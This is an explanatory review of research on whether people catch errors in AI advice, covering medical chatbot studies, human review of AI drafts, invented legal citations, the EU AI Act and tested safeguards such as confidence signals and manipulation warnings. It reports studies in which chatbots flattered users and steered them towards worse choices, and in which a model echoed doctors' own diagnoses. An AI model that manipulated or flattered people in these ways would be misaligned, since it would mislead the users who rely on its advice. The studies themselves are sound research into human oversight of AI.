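People who used ChatGPT became more likely to give forecasts with decimals. The researchers took this as a sign of overconfidence, but people might also have used decimals because the chatbot did.

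The researchers' main explanation for the optimism is that ChatGPT, which had no live market data in the experiment, extrapolated from Nvidia's past rise. Later work makes this explanation more plausible. Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026) summarises a talk by Clifton Green, a finance professor at Emory University, on how language models rank shares by expected return. The models relied strongly on past returns, and rewording the prompt reduced the bias only modestly.

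An executive could check every figure in such a forecast and still accept it, because the past prices would be correct. She would learn more by asking what the forecast would be if the recent rise stopped. If the answer is much lower, the forecast depends on the trend, and she can decide whether she believes the rise will continue.

### Members of the public with medical questions

Patients usually know less about medicine than executives know about business, and they often consult chatbots without a professional to check the reply. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), doctors evaluated 888 replies from four chatbots to 222 questions about primary care. Nobody had planted any errors. The share of replies the doctors judged problematic ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Meta's Llama 3. They considered 5% of Claude's replies unsafe,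 and 13% of those from GPT-4o and Llama.

Even at a 5% rate of unsafe replies, a person who asked ten such questions would have about a 40% chance of receiving at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰), if the errors were independent. These figures describe models from 2025 or earlier. Doctors identified the problems, so the figures don't show whether patients would have noticed them.

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom descriptions of medical situations and asked what they would do and which conditions they had considered. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

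Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Models given the full scenario | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

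People without a model were more likely than people with one to identify a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times as high. The two groups were about equally likely to choose the right course of action. The models themselves were much worse at choosing what a patient should do than at naming what might be wrong.

GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when given the full scenario, but only 65.7% of the time in conversations with participants. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with incomplete information, and users later supplied what was missing in only seven of those. Some people also asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, and so received narrow replies.

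Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct. Random picks from the suggestions would have been correct about 34% of the time, so participants were barely able to tell the good suggestions from the bad. The comparison isn't exact, because participants could also list conditions they had thought of themselves.

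In separate conversations, two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One received the right advice, to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Comparing the replies would reveal that one was wrong, but each person saw only one and so had little to judge it by.

A few users steered a conversation away from a mistake, and one apparently withheld a symptom to test whether the model's suggestions would fit it. But another user explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

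Testing a model without human users would not have revealed these problems. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of medical exam questions on a topic correctly, while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded in the matching scenario. Patients simulated by another language model also did better than real people.

The participants had no symptoms of their own, so they may have been less motivated than real patients and less able to answer a model's questions. The three models are from 2024, and a newer model that asked for the missing symptoms might prevent much of the first loss. It would reduce the second only if it also made fewer wrong suggestions or helped people choose among its suggestions.

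### How much is known about catching errors in advice

Users don't reliably catch errors in advice. Trained doctors did worse when the advice they received contained errors, consultants adopted a wrong recommendation, and members of the public barely distinguished good suggestions from bad. But these experiments don't establish how often users of current models would miss a mistake. Qazi and colleagues planted their errors, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose a case that GPT-4 would get wrong. Bean and colleagues studied errors that arose naturally, but newer models have since surpassed the ones they tested.

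Newer models probably give better advice, so fewer errors would reach users. But users wouldn't necessarily catch a larger share of the errors that remain, because these may be subtler and people may check less as they get used to good advice.

None of these studies measured how often users catch errors in free-form advice from a current model. To measure this, researchers could collect a model's replies to real requests and have several specialists mark the errors, including omissions and bad assumptions, before users see the replies. The researchers would then record which flawed points users reject and which sound points they reject by mistake. The specialists would sometimes disagree about what counts as an error, so the researchers would need to report separate results for errors that all the specialists marked and errors that only some marked.

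Such a test would also need to count errors that users catch without correcting the text. For example, a user could catch the error about the wall lamp by asking whether the landlord would lower the rent, without changing any figures.

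## Human review as a safeguard

Many organisations guard against wrong advice by requiring a human to approve a model's output before it takes effect. The manager's board, for example, might require her signature on any purchasing analysis that a chatbot has drafted. Whether this protects the firm depends on what she does before she signs.

### Approval, supervision and accountability

"Human oversight" can mean approving each output, supervising a process or being accountable afterwards. A clerk who approves every letter that a chatbot writes to customers can stop individual mistakes. A supervisor who looks at samples, complaints and error rates will miss most single mistakes, but she may notice that the chatbot keeps misreading one type of contract. A director who is accountable afterwards has to explain the harm and put it right. Accountability doesn't stop errors by itself, but the prospect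 of blame may make people check more carefully.

One person can do all three, but organisations sometimes treat accountability as if it were review. A clerk who signs 300 letters in a four-hour afternoon is accountable for all of them, but he has only 48 seconds for each and has probably read few of them properly.

### What review depends on

The case for approving each output has five premises:

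1. The reviewer can recognise an error.
2. She has the information and time to look for one.
3. She forms a view that doesn't depend on the output.
4. She has the authority to reject it.
5. She rejects wrong outputs more readily than right ones.

How well people recognise errors depends on the task. Anyone can check a contract date against the contract, but the patients in the British experiment could barely tell a chatbot's good suggestions from its bad ones.

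Reviewers often have little time because the model was used to save time. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) points out that checking can use up the hours the tool saved. If an employer sets workloads assuming that review is quick, reviewers have to rush.

A model can influence a reviewer's judgment without the reviewer noticing. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public made simulated decisions about defendants. Seeing a risk score led them to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. A reviewer can therefore disagree with a model's conclusion and still give more weight to the factors it emphasizes.

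Reviewers usually have formal authority to reject an output, but doing so may take extra work. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override. This may discourage careless overrides, but it also makes accepting a wrong output easier than rejecting it.

Giving people the authority to override a tool also doesn't make them good at judging when to do so. Green describes London police officers who judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. US judges, by contrast, often override a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant. Some may have had good reasons that the tool didn't account for, but Green also found that judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, which is harder to defend.

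The list leaves out motivation. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives four conditions for effective oversight: the power to intervene, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. Krafton's chief executive had the power to reject ChatGPT's takeover plan, but the plan served his goal. Other reviewers may see no reason to bother. According to Axios, a March 2026 paper found that service workers skipped validation mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends making the reviewer's job more meaningful and satisfying. This is plausible, but the recommendation is based on design workshops and theory, not on evidence that reviewers caught more errors.

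### What review achieves in 1,000 answers

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and a reviewer overrides 20% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones. These are roughly the override rates in Shaw and Nave's first puzzle experiment.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50 wrong answers | 40 | 10 |
| 950 right answers | about 883 | about 67 |

The effect on accuracy depends on what happens to the rejected answers. If a specialist rechecks all 77 and always finds the right answer, the number of errors falls from 50 to 40. But if the reviewer substitutes her own answers and each question has only one right answer, about 67 right answers become wrong. Even if she corrects all ten errors she caught, about 107 answers are wrong, more than twice as many as before the review.

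If *w* is the share of answers that are wrong, replacing rejected answers improves accuracy only when:

> w × 20% > (1 − w) × 7%
>
> w > 7 / 27 ≈ 26%

A reviewer with these override rates should therefore treat a rejection as a reason to investigate, unless the chatbot is wrong more than a quarter of the time.

If each review takes three minutes and each rejected answer takes another ten to investigate, reviewers need about 63 hours to catch ten errors, or just over six hours per error. That is worthwhile if a typical error would lock the firm into a bad contract, but not if it would only misspell a customer's name.

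Choosing which answers to review can save more time per error caught than reviewing them better. If the reviewer caught 60% of the errors and rejected only 2% of the right answers, she would spend about 1.9 hours per error caught. If she kept her original rates but the firm picked out 200 risky answers containing 40 of the errors, she would spend about 1.7 hours. However, she would catch only eight errors and never see the ten in the other 800 answers.

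Rates from the laboratory may not apply at work. The participants in the puzzle experiment had little at stake, and others who received pay and feedback overrode about 42% of wrong answers. A professional reviewer may also know more and have the source documents. But the chatbot in the experiment was wrong about half the time, and people who see one error in 20 answers, day after day, may check less carefully. An organisation can measure its own rates by planting errors in the reviewers' work, as the experimenters did.

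### When checking is easy and nobody checks

Legal citations should be ideal for human review. A citation names a court decision and gives its location, so a lawyer can look it up in minutes. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool that does this. In a widely reported 2023 ruling, a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented.

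Lawyers and members of the public have continued to file invented material in court. Damien Charlotin, a French researcher, keeps a database of court decisions about such filings. It contained 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

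The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) shows that such a mistake can remain after hours of work. Steven Howe, a lawyer with 40 years' experience, represented a man appealing his sentence. A member of Howe's staff uploaded court documents to CoCounsel, a legal AI product, to produce a first draft of the main brief. Howe then worked on the draft for six hours. The judges became suspicious partly because the brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results".

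The brief contained three quotations that do not appear in the sources it cited. It also claimed that the court had reversed a longer sentence in an earlier case, when the court had upheld it. Howe admitted that he hadn't adequately verified the draft. On 3 April 2026, the court removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. His client had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

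Judges have made the same mistake. In 2025, two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew and replaced orders that their staff had drafted with AI, as Bloomberg Government's *Judges Admit to AI Use After Made-Up Rulings Called Out* (2025) reports. The orders misquoted state law, attributed invented quotations to defendants and referred to people who were not in the case, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

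Judges Wingate and Neals had both signed the orders, The Washington Times (2025) reported, but neither order had gone through their usual review, according to Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors in US court rulings* (2025). Wingate now requires a second, independent review of every draft and a printed copy of every case it cites. Neals has banned his clerks and interns from using AI to draft opinions or orders.

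These failures differ from those in the experiments, where people who followed wrong advice on a puzzle may have examined it and found it convincing. Howe didn't check the quotations properly, though he could have discovered they were false by opening the cases. Making that check hard to skip, as Wingate's printed copies do, would therefore help more than training lawyers to recognise suspicious citations.

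Looking up citations also catches only some errors. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* lists five kinds of citation error. A database search can show that a case doesn't exist or that its name doesn't match the citation. But someone has to read the decision to find a wrong page number, a misquotation or a misrepresented ruling. The authorities in Howe's brief were all real, so a search for nonexistent cases would have found nothing wrong.

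Errors of this harder kind may be becoming more common. Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, writes that the problem now often involves false quotations or statements attributed to real cases. The brief in that case contained 16 invented quotations. Hicks describes subtler failures, in which strong models drop good arguments from earlier filings or concede points that the client didn't need to give up. Only a lawyer who knows the case is likely to notice these failures.

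### Why the number of court cases is not an error rate

Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By 23 November, he had found 117 for the fourth, which would be about 200 for the whole quarter at the same pace. He attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. Some of the decline may disappear as the counts are updated, because he may not yet have found all the recent decisions.

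Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database covers only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It would miss a fake citation that neither the judge nor the opposing lawyer noticed, so its total can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain errors.

Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many filings people wrote with AI, and nobody has a reliable figure. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* estimates that more than a third of the 2026 complaints it examined from Santa Clara County, California, showed signs of AI-assisted drafting. But one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) told the Senate that it does not systematically track judges' responses to such filings nationally.

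The total is even less informative about how often lawyers who review AI drafts catch errors. When a lawyer deletes a fake case from a draft, no court hears about it, so the database contains none of the errors that lawyers caught and only some of those they missed. It would look the same whether lawyers caught 50% of errors or 99%, as long as the same number reached the courts and judges noticed them equally often. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered".

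### Whether a review rule can do harm

Requiring human review can make people feel safe even when the review fails to catch errors. Green, then a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted fully automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input without precisely defining "meaningful".

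Green argues that policies requiring human review legitimise flawed systems, because people can't reliably provide the oversight the policies require. An agency that would struggle to defend its software can point to the employee who makes the final decision, and can blame that employee if something goes wrong.

Green's clearest example is a Black man whom Detroit police arrested after an incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief blamed the investigators and said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". Yet he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, officers reviewing 1,000 matches would have to reject about 960. Green thinks responsibility lay mainly with the police leaders and companies that had put such a system into use.

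He also finds a contradiction in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 ruling that judges may consult a risk score when sentencing. The court approved the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score, but a score can improve sentences only if it changes some of them.

The best reply to Green is that review does more than catch wrong predictions. Software that calculates a benefit may have no record that a claimant lost her job yesterday, and she needs someone who can listen to her and change the result. Green himself mentions a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, perhaps because they could also consider what the caller had reported. His evidence also comes mostly from risk scores and similar predictions. He argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one, but checking a chatbot's memo is often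 easier than writing it, since confirming a quotation takes less time than finding one.

This reply weakens Green's general claim about what people can do, but not his objection to relying on review that nobody has tested. Lawyers could have checked citations, and many didn't. Green also doesn't want governments to let algorithms decide alone. He proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned form of review works, and then obtain public approval. Before relying on the manager's signature, her board could apply a simpler version by asking how many errors her reviews have caught.

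### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations for human decisions.

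Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed it (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. A tool that ranks job applicants would usually count as high-risk, but a chatbot that helps the manager compare suppliers would not.

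Article 14 improves on the vaguer policies that Green criticised, because it specifies what overseers must be able to do. But overseers who are aware of automation bias may still fail to resist it. Green cites a review that found that the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a company could provide a warning and an override button without knowing whether anyone uses them well.

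US professional rules make individual lawyers responsible for the work they supervise. Rule 5.3 of the American Bar Association's model rules, which individual states adapt, requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that their assistants' conduct is compatible with the lawyers' own duties. The Sixth Circuit cited this rule when it held that attorney Howe could not leave the supervision of AI-generated work to his staff. It added that lawyers must verify what they submit "no matter the tools" they use.

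Courts disagree about whether AI needs its own rule. The court in the *Fletcher* case considered requiring everyone who files a document to certify either that they used no generative AI or that a person had checked its text, but dropped the proposal after several commenters argued that existing rules already required accuracy. One state has since required filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. This wording is more specific, but people can still sign the verification without checking.

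### When the model is better than its reviewer

Review is harder to justify when the model's judgement is at least as good as the reviewer's. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that the professionals led by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026 but had been 20 points a year before that. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion on a separate test. Most people who review a model's forecasts are not professional forecasters, so the model will often forecast better than they do.

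*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two. It tended to improve on both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Most of these systems were older than today's chatbots, and the averages cover very different tasks, but the pattern fits the review calculation, in which a reviewer who can't tell when a good system is wrong mostly overrides right answers.

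A weaker forecaster can still contribute something. If neither the model nor the reviewer tends to guess too high or too low, giving her forecast some weight reduces the average squared error when:

> correlation between their errors < model's typical error / reviewer's typical error

Suppose her typical error is 1.5 times the model's and the correlation between their errors is 0.5. The correlation is below the limit, which is then about 0.67, so her forecast is useful. But the best mix gives it a weight of only about 14%, and the mix's squared error is just under 4% lower than the model's. If she overrode the model every time, her forecast would have a weight of 100% and the squared error would be 2.25 times the model's.

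A manager has better reason to override the model when she has information the model lacks. If her engineer heard this morning that the new supplier's factory has flooded, she should reject a forecast of prompt deliveries, even if the model has a good record. Without such information, she may do more good by supervising the process, for example by comparing the model's past delivery forecasts with what happened and looking for the kinds of orders it forecasts badly. Even with a more accurate forecast, she still has to decide how much risk the firm should accept.

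### Testing understanding instead of asking for a signature

A signature is weak evidence of review because people can sign a document in a second whether or not they have read it. A US lawyer who signs a filing already affirms that existing law or a serious argument supports it, and the two judges signed their faulty orders. Some institutions have begun to ask for evidence that is harder to provide without understanding the work.

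STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each paper submitted for its 2027 meeting to include a video of an author explaining it. Its programme committee (2026) says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, but each may submit at most five papers, and the submissions are public and carry their authors' names. The previous two meetings received about 800 submissions each, while the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026.

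The video puts most of the extra work on the author, which matters when reviewers have twice as many papers to read. However, an author could read out a script that a model wrote. An author can also understand a proof well and still miss a mistake in it, so the committee still has to check the proof. The rule is experimental, and nobody has yet shown that it leads to better papers.

Live questions are harder to prepare for. In *How Will We Judge?*, Lance Fortnow (2026) describes how a group of theory researchers has urged hiring committees to consider only a few of a candidate's recent works and test how well the candidate understands them. The manager's board could likewise take five minutes before voting on the new supplier to ask her how far orders could fall before the change lost money, and which document gives the price of the moulds. If she can't answer, the board should postpone the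 vote until she has checked.

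## Ways of working that have been tested

The board's questions come after the manager has finished her analysis. Researchers have also tested changes to the analysis itself, for example by varying when people consult the model, what appears beside its advice and what they must do before accepting it. Some of these changes should help people get more from good advice, and others should help them reject bad advice.

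A change that makes people reject more bad advice may only make them more suspicious of all advice. Suppose a warning label raises the share of wrong answers a reviewer overrides from 20% to 40%, and the share of right answers she overrides from 7% to 19%. Her d′, which measures how well she tells right answers from wrong ones, barely changes (0.63 before, 0.62 after). If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, she catches 10 more errors but rejects about 114 more right answers.

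### Thinking first or asking first

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people in the United States to act as city council members. In the scenario, a company had polluted the city's water and offered a settlement if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents of varying reliability, including a toxicity brochure and a campaign group's pamphlet, and wrote an essay justifying their decision.

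Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. Some could question a chatbot based on GPT-4o that had all the documents, either during the first third of that time, during the last third, or throughout. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each assessment of a source's trustworthiness. They lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors.

| Average essay score | Chatbot early | Chatbot throughout | Chatbot late | No chatbot |
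|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start did significantly better than those who got it for about the last three minutes. Their lead over people with no chatbot could be due to chance. With 30 minutes, the pattern reversed, though no two groups differed significantly. There is strong evidence that the effect of timing depended on how long people had (p < 0.001). By a rough calculation from the published averages, people who began alone scored about 1.2 points (2.8 standard errors) more than those who began with the chatbot.

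People who began with the chatbot seem to have stopped looking for arguments of their own. When given 30 minutes instead of 10, people who worked alone at first made about two more arguments that didn't come from the chatbot, while those who had it from the start made almost no more. People with constant access also remembered less. After 30 minutes, they could summarise about two of the seven documents, compared with three for people who had no chatbot.

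Late access to the chatbot made essays less one-sided but didn't raise their scores above those of people working alone. Zhi and colleagues measured one-sidedness as the difference between the number of arguments for and against the settlement. Among people given 30 minutes, this difference averaged 3.42 with late access and 4.41 with no chatbot, although both groups made about five arguments. If every argument was either for or against the settlement, the side with fewer arguments got about 0.9 per essay with late access and 0.4 with no chatbot.

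An exploratory comparison of drafts suggests how this happened. Of the 48 people with late access and 30 minutes, 15 made their essays more balanced once the chatbot became available. Eight of those 15 had argued only against the settlement, then added about two arguments for it that the chatbot had also given. A more balanced essay isn't necessarily better, since the evidence may favour one side. And because the scores count arguments, they can't show who made the better decision.

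Doctors scored about the same whether they saw a model's analysis before or after giving their own answers. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 US doctors diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the model's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered alone first scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the analysis and revising. The three-point gap could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the analysis first did 8.9 points better. The model did well on these cases by itself, so its advice was mostly good. The order might matter more if the advice contained serious errors.

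In the trial, the model also tended to repeat doctors' own answers when given them. Doctors who answered first pasted their diagnoses into the chat. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when those diagnoses were in the chat, and 3% of the time when they weren't. Telling the model to ignore the doctor's answer didn't always work. The manager can avoid this problem by writing down her view outside the chat.

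### Confidence signals beside the advice

After finding that flawed advice lowered doctors' scores, Qazi and colleagues tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave six written cases to 72 doctors with AI training, along with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. They planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. Some doctors saw only the advice. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a confidence rating for each case, averaged from three models from different developers.

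The rating came with a coloured light. According to the trial's registration, reproduced in Syfrah (2026), red meant that the average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant that it was at least that high but under 100%, and green meant that it was 100%.

Doctors who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This average covers all six cases, so it doesn't reveal whether they also rejected more of the sound advice. It is compatible with different combinations of gains and losses:

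> (change on sound cases + change on flawed cases) / 2 = 7.6

If the signals made no difference on the sound cases, they raised scores on the flawed ones by 15.2 points. If doctors did 3 points worse on the sound cases because they distrusted good advice, the gain on the flawed ones was 18.2 points. With those figures, the signals would improve average scores only if more than about 14% of the advice was wrong:

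> w × 18.2 > (1 − w) × 3
>
> w > 3 / 21.2 ≈ 14%

Because the signals vary from case to case, they could help doctors tell good advice from bad, which a general warning can't do. But the trial probably makes them look more useful than they would be in practice, because the researchers planted the errors in ChatGPT's advice and there was no particular reason for the three other models to make the same ones. When models do share an error, a green light could make a doctor more confident in it. The trial also tested the accuracy reminder and the lights together, so it can't show which of them helped.

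### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they can see or accept advice, for example by requiring them to give their own answer first. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues found that these designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did. But users often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, as Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues recount in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

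The experiment by Ghosh and colleagues suggests that some questions reduce overreliance on a model more than others. They gave 214 people writing tasks in which a model produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, some participants answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some answered "what if" questions about how the result would differ if a key step changed, and some answered both. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental effort. Combining the two kinds didn't help and may have made things worse. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so their preferences would have been a poor guide for choosing a design.

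In an experiment with 373 people, three forcing designs didn't reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgments about psychiatric patients' risk of violence (cited in *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026).

Their own experiment, from August 2026, tested warnings about manipulation. The researchers had 150 people plan a trip to Paris and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them at ten points. For instance, it flattered them and praised a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. Some participants read about such tactics beforehand. Others saw a cartoon dog bark when a separate model detected manipulation, along with a message inviting them to think again. One group also had to write an example of manipulation beforehand, and another had to reply to each warning in writing.

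| Help (30 people in each group) | Steered suggestions followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example | 59.3% |
| Warning at the time | 53.7% |
| Warning at the time, plus a required reply | 63.0% |

Only the plain warning given at the time made a statistically significant difference. Requiring a reply had no detectable benefit, though the groups were too small to tell whether it did any harm. No form of help significantly increased the share of manipulative messages that people flagged, and 80% of participants never flagged one. People can evidently resist a suggestion without identifying what is wrong with it.

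The warnings may have worked partly by making people more suspicious. At eight of the ten points, resisting meant declining a suggestion, which someone who distrusted everything would also do. The hotel choice is better evidence because one option was worse on both price and ratings. Half of the people without help chose the worse option, compared with 13% of those who saw plain warnings.

Roughly a third of the plain warnings were false alarms. Measured against the researchers' script, the warnings caught about 8.7 of the 10 planned manipulations but also appeared after 4.1 of the 18 other replies. People tolerated this for about half an hour, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that repeated warnings lose their effect. The manager might soon ignore a tool that gave such warnings every day.

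### Teaching people where a model fails

A reminder that chatbots make mistakes doesn't help the manager decide which answers to doubt. Knowing what kinds of question her model tends to get wrong might help. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues taught people about the weaknesses of GPT-3.5, but this did not make them more accurate when they answered questions with the model's help.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, suspected that the accuracy of people's answers was the wrong measure, since someone may know the model is unreliable on a question and still not know the answer. They asked 20 people whether they would use the model for each of 20 exam questions, taught them its strengths and weaknesses, and asked again. After the lesson, 18 of the 20 were better at predicting when the model would fail.

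The lesson didn't help with every subject. Correct predictions rose from 13% to 87% on general facts and from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Stringham and colleagues think people applied some of the lessons to questions they didn't fit. These figures are rough, because the 20 questions covered more than a dozen subjects. Participants also saw the same questions twice, and the study had no untaught group for comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from the second try.

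Such lessons may also become less useful as models improve. In a set of school mathematics problems, the researchers looked for topics on which a model was wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five such topics, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors, while GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2%. A person who avoided using GPT-4o on that topic would still encounter almost nine-tenths of its errors.

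### Using a model to reduce one's own biases

The measures so far protect people from a model's mistakes, but a model might also help people avoid their own. The Behavioural Insights Team, which applies research on behaviour to policy, tested this with 3,793 adults in the United Kingdom and the United States in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). One group had no model, a second could ask Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice, a third had to consult it before answering, and a fourth had to consult a version that asked reflective questions instead of giving answers.

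In one scenario, participants had booked a hotel room for a club meeting when a library offered a better room for free. The money they had already spent shouldn't have affected the choice, but among people without a model, those who had paid a $300 fee were 29 percentage points more likely to keep the hotel than those who had paid a $30 deposit. The table compares the people without a model with those who had to consult the ordinary version.

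| Irrelevant detail | Its effect without a model | Its effect with required advice |
|---|---|---|
| A larger sum already spent on the hotel | 29 points more kept the hotel | 16 points |
| One unlucky trip on the more reliable of two routes | 32 points more switched to the worse route | 10 points |
| A random high number instead of a low one before an estimate of daily US births | Typical estimate about 24,000 higher | About 2,000 higher |
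| An extra, clearly inferior magazine offer | 10 points fewer chose the cheapest offer | 30 points fewer |

The advice reduced the first three effects but increased the last one. BIT found in user testing that the model could correctly identify that the inferior offer was there to sell the expensive one, then recommend the expensive one anyway. The manager therefore shouldn't assume that a model has avoided a bias just because it has named the bias.

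People probably improved because they received good answers, not because they reasoned better. The reflective version did not significantly reduce the first three effects, but it made people's answers to two trolley dilemmas more consistent. When BIT later removed the model and posed two similar problems, people who had used it showed no less bias than the others.

Dropout makes all these results less certain. Among people without a model, 94% finished, compared with 70% of those with required advice and 65% of those with the reflective version. BIT calculated that, in the worst case, some of the effects could shrink substantially or reverse.

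### Explanations, sources and statements of uncertainty

An explanation can make a mistake more convincing, even though it should help people spot it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in *Nature Medicine* of nearly 800 people who used an AI tool for skin conditions. Persuasive explanations made laypeople more likely to trust the tool whether it was right or wrong. The effect was much weaker, but still present, among people with clinical training.

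An explanation seems to help when it makes the answer easier to check. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five experiments, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. For example, pointing to the clause that states a contract's end date makes the date easier to check, but writing three paragraphs on why a new supplier is reliable doesn't make that claim easier to check.

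References can also make checking easier, but users often don't open them. Labels can also be ineffective. In a shopping experiment that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, marking promoted products as "Sponsored" didn't significantly reduce their influence.

A statement of uncertainty is useful to the extent that it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones. In an invented example, 10% of a model's answers are wrong, and the model adds "I'm not certain" to 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. An answer with the caveat then has a 25% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% for answers overall, which is a reason to check it. If the model adds the caveat to every answer, an answer with the caveat is no more likely to be wrong than average, and the caveat can only make readers trust all the answers less.

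### Better judgment or less trust

None of these experiments proves that a measure improves people's ability to tell right advice from wrong, or that it only lowers their trust. Some come closer than others:

| Measure | Evidence on telling right from wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence signals | Promising, but the overall score combines sound and flawed advice | Running three more models for each case |
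| Questions about assumptions | Less overreliance, which alone can't rule out general suspicion | A pause before each draft |
| Plain warnings at the time | Fewer people chose the worse hotel, but suspicion could explain much of the rest | Frequent false alarms |
| Lessons about a model's failures | Better predictions on average, worse in some subjects | Training that needs updating with each new model |

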